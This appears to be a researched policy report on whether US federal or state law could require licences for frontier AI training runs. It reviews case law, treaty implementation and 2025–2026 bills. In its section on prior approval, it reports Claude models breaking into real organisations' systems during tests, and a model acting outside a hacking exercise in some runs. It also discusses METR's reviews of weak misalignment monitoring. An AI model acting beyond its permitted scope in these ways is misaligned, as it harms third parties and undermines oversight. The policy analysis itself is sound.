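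Writing the rules would probably be the slowest part of the system. In the usual process Mark and Scher describe, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days in between, or 180 for complex rules. With a 60-day comment period, these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time officials need to draft the rule and answer comments.

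The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a second wait whenever an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's final review is included. The Act would apply even if fewer than ten companies needed a licence at first, because the budget office's regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as applying to at least ten.

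Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from all of this. But a president could waive the White House review without Congress, because it rests on an executive order. Skipping public comment is riskier, because comments give the agency a record for defending its standards, which courts would examine closely in a First Amendment challenge. Congress could instead write the first set of criteria into the act and let the agency update its technical tests after a short comment period.

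A federal licence could also require an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which can include permits, and a large training run uses a lot of electricity. Congress would probably want to specify whether the licensing office had to study the effects of that electricity use.

### Whether a state could act first

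California and New York can legislate under the general authority of states to protect public safety, so they do not need a specific grant of power in the federal Constitution. The First Amendment limits them as it limits Congress. They are also limited by the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade, even when Congress has not legislated on the subject.

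The most recent major case favours the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms are in other states. By analogy, New York might be able to forbid the sale of any model trained without approval, even one trained in Texas.

Opponents rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm a16z acknowledges that a recent ruling narrowed the doctrine but says it is "far from dormant", and argues that several recent state AI proposals are vulnerable. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) disagrees about laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He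 writes that whether these laws make people safer is a policy judgment, and that courts are unlikely to replace the legislature's answer with their own.

Bullock is probably right about disclosure, but his argument would be weaker for a state licensing requirement. Six justices in *Ross* accepted that courts may still weigh the burdens of a neutral law. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer some staff time, but if California refused a licence, it could delay a product for the whole country if the company did not want to release it without California. The Court struck down a safety rule for that kind of reason in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois had required an unusual type of mudguard on trucks, which interfered with trucking between states and had no clear safety advantage.

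A later federal licence could still override a state licence that survived all this. After Congress created the NRC's licensing system, the Supreme Court ruled in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) that nuclear safety was a federal matter, but it upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason, the unsolved cost of nuclear waste. A state would struggle to find an economic reason for refusing a training run. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September draft bill from Senate negotiators would have both overridden state AI laws and given the federal government power to block models.

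### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order did not cancel any of them, since a president generally cannot override state law by order. As Bullock explains, it told federal agencies to act against the laws. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal transparency standard that would displace state ones.

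A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name, but the final version dropped that passage and named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Progress was slow. The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but the other agencies missed their March deadlines, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In June the Commerce Department still had not published its list. Two Republican members of Congress had complained to the department about the RAISE Act in a February letter (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

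Bullock considers the threat to grants the most powerful part of the order. It may put more than $21 billion of federal broadband money at risk. But California and New York can afford to lose their share more easily than small rural states can, so the threat is weakest against two of the three states with frontier AI laws.

In the first lawsuit, xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined on April 24, the first time the federal government had directly entered litigation against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The Colorado law required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms used in lending, admissions and hiring. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg and the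 department's own statement. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered an injunction, the law firm Jenner & Block reported. The state had repealed the law by mid-July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither lawsuit tested a frontier safety law. The equal protection argument would not apply to SB 53, which does not treat people differently by race or sex. A state licence would be much easier for the task force to challenge than SB 53, because it would burden trade and speech more heavily.

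The federal government's power over foreign affairs also limits state laws. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it conflicted with the president's policy of settling claims on those policies through diplomacy. Even a disclosure law can therefore be preempted if it interferes with an international agreement. But states can still cooperate with foreign governments in some ways. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected the Trump administration's challenge to an agreement that linked the state's carbon market with Quebec's.

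The federal government also could not fulfil a treaty by ordering the states to license developers. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress cannot force state officials to run a federal programme, in that case background checks on gun buyers. Congress could invite states to help, and about forty already license many uses of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC. A single federal office seems simpler for frontier AI, because there would be few applicants and large risks outside the licensing state.

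### Joining a licensing treaty

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty if two thirds of the senators present consent, which means 67 votes in a full Senate. The alternative is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve as they would an ordinary law. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization this way. Congress also approved the interim SALT agreement, which limited American and Soviet missiles, by joint resolution in 1972.

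An ordinary bill usually needs a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The second route therefore requires seven fewer senators than Article II does, but it also requires the House's approval. Some senators would object that a treaty of this importance belongs under Article II, but courts have been reluctant to intervene. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico because it considered the choice of route a political question.

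Ratifying a treaty would not by itself give any official the power to refuse a training run. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned the *Avena* judgment on Mexican prisoners' convictions, which President George W. Bush had told state courts to obey. The Supreme Court ruled that American courts could not enforce the treaties behind the judgment without a statute, and that the president could not replace that statute with a memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation to comply with the judgment.

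The need for a statute is even clearer for a licensing treaty, because only Congress can appropriate money for a licensing office. American lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress could approve the treaty and create the office in one bill. An Article II treaty would normally need two votes, one in the Senate on the treaty and a later one in Congress on the statute, and the second can take years. The Senate consented to a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2008, but the United States ratified it only in 2015, after Congress had passed the necessary criminal laws.

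Giving power to the treaty's institutions would raise a further problem. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could veto an American training run, and other drafts would let an international body change the thresholds. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had made after the United States joined. The court treated these decisions as political commitments and doubted that Congress could give an international body power to make American law. An implementing act could reduce the problem by having an American official issue each licence and making the inspectors' consent one of the conditions.

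### How far a treaty extends federal power

A treaty can give Congress power it would otherwise lack. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada. Lower courts had earlier struck down a similar law that was not based on a treaty.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) made that power less certain. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on a friend's car, mailbox and door handle, causing a minor burn on the friend's thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court read the law as not covering such a local crime because Congress had not clearly said it should. It left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, though three justices would have limited the treaty power.

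This dispute matters less for frontier AI because Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce. *Bond* is relevant mainly to how Congress drafts the act. A court might narrow an act that banned "unlicensed AI training" without a threshold, but an act that specified training runs above 10^26 FLOP would leave little doubt about what Congress meant.

A treaty cannot remove the First Amendment problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the military convictions of two women for killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. The government had relied on agreements with those countries that allowed American military trials there. The lead opinion held that no agreement with another country can free Congress or the president from the limits of the Constitution.

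*Boos v. Barry* (1988) applied the same principle to speech. A law in Washington, D.C., banned signs critical of a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy, and the government defended it as a way to meet treaty duties to protect diplomats' dignity. The Court struck down the ban on signs. A treaty might still help the government show that preventing dangerous training runs is a compelling interest.

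### The chemical weapons act as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 shows what a statute would have to contain. The Act makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, provides for a national authority to deal with the international organisation that oversees the treaty, and requires companies to keep records and admit international inspectors. Business information that companies hand over under the Act is protected from public records requests.

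The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant to search a business that does not agree to the search, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The Senate made its consent to the convention conditional on this protection for inspections, and the act provides for warrants when a company refuses entry. Inspectors would probably need the same procedure to examine a data centre under an AI treaty.

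The act's provision letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security would be a poor model. The convention contains no such exception, and other countries could reasonably doubt the value of American inspections if the president can refuse them. The same clause in an AI act would give every rival a reason to demand the same exception.

The United States was also slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the convention took effect five days later. Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its regulations until the end of 1999, so the United States declared its chemical industry in 2000, about three years late. During a similar delay for an AI treaty, developers would release several generations of models.

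A frontier AI act would itself have to include the power to refuse a training run, because the major questions doctrine makes it too risky to leave that power to regulation. The 1998 chemical weapons act mostly covers bans and inspections, and the approval rule for facilities that make the most dangerous chemicals is in the Commerce Department's regulations. Congress could leave that rule to regulation because it affected very few facilities and little commerce.

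## Bills in Congress that would let the federal government block or halt a model

Members of Congress have proposed federal powers over frontier models that range from mandatory audits to a ban on the most capable systems. A licensing treaty would probably require a developer to get approval for each training run, and none of the proposals clearly does. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a training run already under way. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency was ready to review models.

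None of the proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Audits and early access

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) gives officials the least power of the proposals. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and their $500 million revenue test for large developers. It excludes any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, so a start-up with no sales would not count as a frontier developer.

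Under the draft, large developers would publish safety frameworks, much as they do in California. Every six months they would also need a review by a licensed "independent verification organization", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. California's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to make such a substantive judgment. But the draft gives no official the power to stop a model because the verifier found the risk too high. Violations would cost up to $1 million each per day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions.

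The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws contain no licensing power, so the United States would not lose any by suspending them. The draft would also give the country disclosure rules that apply in all fifty states.

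A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would turn the early access in the administration's voluntary framework into a legal duty.

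Warner's bill defines frontier models as those that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). Because the definition is based on capability, it would cover a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would give the NSA access and time, but apparently no veto. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rule, or $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue might pay rather than comply. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 21, according to Policy Soup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks* (2026).

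### Taking part in federal tests without having to pass

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a rule that looks much more like a licence. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would run a programme to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data, weights and other details on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system "unless that person is in compliance" with both duties.

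The rule requires a developer to take part in the tests as a condition of releasing a model, but the model doesn't have to pass them. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it had evaluated. The text sets no result that a model must achieve, and no official has to approve the report. A developer that had cooperated could therefore release a model that performed very poorly. The text also doesn't say that the tests must be finished before release.

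The 2025 bill's sponsors probably wanted test results before they chose a standard for refusing a model. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later rules, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements". This order is reasonable, but it postpones the licence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

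An official could still delay a release by continuing to ask for documents, much as the FDA did with thalidomide. The Energy Department would have less power to do this than the FDA had, because it may request only what the testing programme needs, and a developer could ask a court whether another request was necessary.

The bill covers developers above a set compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These developers must take part in the programme once they have taken steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for materials early. The prohibition covers only deployment, which means giving people outside the company access to the system. A developer that took part could train any model and use it internally.

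Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part, or released a model anyway, would pay at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily charge for a missing filing. A year of fines at that minimum would equal 73 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The bill has no special appeals procedure and no clause on state law. Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

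### Emergency shutdowns

In July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar requirement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a kill switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and a company that disobeyed a shutdown order would pay up to $20 million.

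The Lieu and Moran bill leaves the hardest definitions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered. Whether the department could stop a training run might depend on those rules. In any case, the department would have the power to stop work rather than license it, since a company would not need permission to build or release anything until an emergency arose.

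Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which PolicyRisk lists as H.R. 9925, contains a more detailed emergency power. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would apply to frontier developers of any size. The June draft's table of contents has no section on such orders.

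The trigger may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means much the same as in California's law, a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that is still far off. A model that could already give expert help with a weapon might qualify while it was still in the laboratory. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and a court might well agree.

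The Secretary can begin with a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary may replace it with a renewable final order of up to 90 days. Each renewal requires new findings.

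In the earlier example, a training run in New York starts on March 1, 2027, and would normally finish on July 24. If the Secretary served a provisional order on April 1, it would lapse on May 16. A final order issued on May 15 could stop the run until August 13, after which the company could resume unless the Secretary had made a new finding. If the law required a licence instead, the company would still be waiting for approval on August 14.

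While an order is in force, the developer's position is close to that of a licence applicant. The order can allow use of the model only with specified safeguards, and it must state the criteria for lifting it. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Violating the order can bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

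In the first weeks, while an order was provisional, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. Once a final order replaced it, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The posted text has 10 × 26, or 260, presumably a typo.) Commerce could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. That is an awkward choice because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, were trained with less computing power than the threshold. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against such a model, however dangerous it was.

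The definition also leaves unclear whether the bill covers a model early in its training run. A frontier model is one that "was trained" above the threshold, and the bill omits the state laws' wording about computing power that a developer intends to use. In the New York example, the run passes 10^26 operations near the end of March. The model would meet the definition by April 1, but if the order came in early March, the company could argue that it had no frontier model to suspend. Against that argument, the bill also mentions developers who have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which would make little sense if no such model could exist until late in the run.

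The bill's routine duties are stricter than the state laws' but don't amount to licensing. It extends New York's filing rule for large developers to the whole country, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for not filing. As in New York, the disclosure statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, so Commerce would have no ground for refusing a complete statement.

A developer counts as "large" here if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition covers companies that spend heavily before they sell much, which the states' $500 million test does not. A start-up with no revenue would still be exempt from the filing rule, however much it spent.

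Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by writing whatever plan it chose. If a company broke its own framework, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it and could seek a fine of up to $1 million per day. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would need a licensed verifier to assess at least twice a year whether their safeguards were adequate.

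If the verifier finds them inadequate, but not so inadequate that disaster is imminent, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then gives the developer an opinion on that answer, which the developer must include in a report to Commerce. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the recommended changes, though regulations might.

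The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events. It notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of them is loss of control of a model, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable if OpenAI's models were above the threshold. Developers would have 72 hours to report.

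### Effects on other federal and state powers

The FRONTIER Act would take some power away from the president. Federal officials could restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act's emergency section, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. Commerce could not cite such a risk to issue another letter like the one to Anthropic, but it could still try to justify an export control for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

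States would lose more power, because the bill would stop them from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The audit and verification category expressly includes any requirement to obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model. States therefore couldn't require a licence, and New York probably couldn't enforce its filing rule. A state might argue that its existing law isn't "new", but that reading would leave in place most of the duties the clause seems meant to replace. The clause has no end date, unlike the June draft's three-year limit.

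In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under the federal act and sue to enforce its disclosure and audit rules, though the emergency orders would remain a federal matter.

### The Senate talks on blocking a release

A third group of legislators has discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court.

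Rozen (2026) first reported for Reuters on September 11 that US Senate negotiators were considering requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks. Under another option, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

Without a text, nobody can say whether this would be a licence. It would be a licence for release if the developer had to satisfy the Secretary before launch. If a model could go on sale unless an official objected, the rule would be a stop power, or a notice-and-wait rule if it included a waiting period. The word "block" suggests officials would have to act, which points to this weaker version. None of the reported terms would require approval for training.

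The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The dispute matters for any power to block a model, because officials who depend on a company's own tests will seldom have strong grounds to overrule the company.

The talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles instead of a bill (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). The framework calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen.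 Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*), both of which a licensing office would need.

### A ban, a pause and then review

The Sanders–Casar bill, introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running and had established "clear rules and model review processes". A new cabinet-level agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command.

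The ban could cover much more than its name suggests. It would apply to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best current models already qualify. A second, narrower definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much harder to test for.

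Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The summary doesn't mention an appeal procedure or the effect on state law.

The pause would be a prohibition rather than a licensing system, because a developer could not apply for an exception by showing that its run was safe. After the pause, the classification would depend on the agency's review process. The review would be a licence if a developer needed a favourable result before it could train, but a stop power if the agency only examined models and ordered changes.

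### Which proposals would create a licence

| Proposal | Unlawful by default? | Individual official decision? | Before the activity? | Refusal on substance? | Conditions, suspension or revocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No | No | No | No | Only through a court |
| Warner | Yes, for release without NSA access | No | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Yes, for release without taking part | No | Yes | No | No |
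| Lieu–Moran | No | Yes, to shut a model down | No | Only in an emergency | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, filing rule | Yes, for development and release | No | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | No | Yes, to halt or restrict | Possible for release, doubtful for training | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Senate talks | Apparently not | Yes | Yes, for release | Yes | Undecided |
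| Sanders–Casar, pause | Yes | No | Yes | No individual review | No |
| Sanders–Casar, later review | Depends on the agency's rules | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Only the last row could have all five elements by itself, and Congress would leave its content to an agency that doesn't exist. The FRONTIER Act has all five across its two rows, but its rule making development unlawful by default is separate from the power to judge safety. A developer that has filed and paid may train until the Secretary finds a reason to stop it.

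If a treaty obliged the United States to require approval for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the FRONTIER Act would fall short, because a developer would not have to justify its run until the Secretary had justified an order. The Warner and Hawley–Blumenthal bills and the reported Senate terms would fall further short, because their restrictions apply to release. The Lieu–Moran bill might cover training, but only in an emergency.

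The Sanders–Casar bill would satisfy the duty during the pause if the pause covered every training run above the threshold, because nobody could then train a large model without a licence. Once the pause ended, the United States would comply only if the new agency had to approve each run in advance and could refuse.

The FRONTIER Act fits the treaty recommended by Scholefield and colleagues much better. Under that treaty, states should pause development when an AI safety institute finds a model's risk unacceptable. The Act would give the Commerce Secretary a clear statutory power to order such a pause, which no US official has now. The standards don't quite match, though. If the institute judged a risk unacceptable but the Secretary could not call it imminent, the United States would lack the power to order the pause it had promised.

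Congress could turn the FRONTIER Act into a licensing law with a fairly short amendment, because the act's filing rule already forbids unregistered development nationwide. The amendment would replace the disclosure statement with Commerce's approval of each run, cover start-ups without revenue, and specify when Commerce must refuse approval. To become a licensing law, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would need a standard for passing the tests and a prohibition that begins with training.

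Either version would also need a way to find training runs whose developers had not applied for a license. In the previous U.S. Congress, S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and provided for oversight of frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing services. An act implementing a licensing treaty could also combine those subjects, so that the office deciding on training runs could see who had the chips to carry them out.

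## The case for and against prior approval, and its political prospects

Congress could create an approval power by amending a bill already before it, but people who take the dangers of frontier models seriously still disagree about whether it should.

### Harm that a later order cannot undo

The main argument for prior approval is that acting later may be too late. If a thief copies a model's weights, or someone makes a pathogen with a model's help, recalling the model cannot undo the harm. A power to stop a model protects the public only if officials learn of a danger before it causes harm, and in 2026 they mostly learned afterwards.

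Sometimes the developer also learned of an incident late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nobody could have reported the incident for about seven months, because nobody knew about it.

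A licence might not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during safety tests, which a licensing office would also require. Government testers make mistakes too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

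Still, an official could have required better containment as a condition of going ahead. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals. Security is probably the easiest justification for requiring approval before training, since an official can inspect the containment before the model exists.

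### The developer as judge of its own model

Disclosure laws leave the decision to go ahead with the company that earns money by doing so. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office quotes promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises.

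Anthropic has since weakened its promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. California's law permits the change.

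Developers have reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, reputation and the views of their own staff. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of Anthropic's costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and blocking many biology questions. But he also wrote that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry works far better if the company stays at the frontier. A company that believes this has a reason not to stop for long, even if it is sincere about safety.

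Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do, not to prove that it works, and adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because licensing does not help much either if the supervisor misses the danger. Washington Mutual and many other lenders that failed in the crisis held charters and had government supervisors.

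### What published reports leave out

Disclosure is supposed to let outsiders judge risk for themselves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a good idea of how far it does. The review, written for METR, assesses Anthropic's conclusion that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

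METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that safety will not last as they improve.

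The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured. The review was fairly light, since it relied on that one document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

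METR had much wider access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's public report in August said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The two statements are consistent, but an official required to act once the speed-up reached two would want to see the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models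 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this proves that officials need a power to refuse, since a law could give them only the unredacted reports. The European Commission can already demand much material of this kind. But a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. That comparison supports licensing more than voluntary access, because bank supervisors work for an authority that can restrict the bank.

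### No tested standard for "safe"

The most serious practical objection to licensing is that nobody knows how to write the test a model would have to pass. Lorica asks who would set the criteria for using an internal model to build its successor, and who would decide whether a model had met them. Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

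METR's experience supports the objection. After more than two months of access, most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. If specialists with this much access are this uncertain, a licensing board would have trouble defending a refusal that depended on a precise figure.

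Supporters of licensing can answer that uncertainty exists under any system, and that the law only determines whether the developer or the public bears it. The United States also licensed commercial reactors long before anyone could reliably estimate the chance of an accident. The first comprehensive study of reactor accident probabilities came out in 1975, nearly two decades after the first large commercial plant opened. Until then, officials relied on cautious engineering rules, such as those requiring strong containment buildings and distance from cities.

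A licensing office for AI could begin the same way, with rules on containment, theft and independent testing. Such a licence would be defensible but limited, because a developer could meet every rule and still train a model with dangerous abilities that nobody predicted.

### Delay, cost and established companies

Officials who approve a harmful product face public anger, while few people notice a useful product that arrives late or never. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Others dispute how much of the fall the law caused, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too.

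The larger the feared harm, the more delay is worth accepting. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion a year and a review delays its release by 30 days, postponing about $820 million in revenue. If the worst possible harm were $1 billion in damage, roughly California's threshold for a catastrophe, the review would have to reduce the chance of that damage by 82 percentage points to be worth the money. If the model might instead help cause a pandemic that killed a million people, and each life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators use, a reduction of about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 16,000, would be enough.

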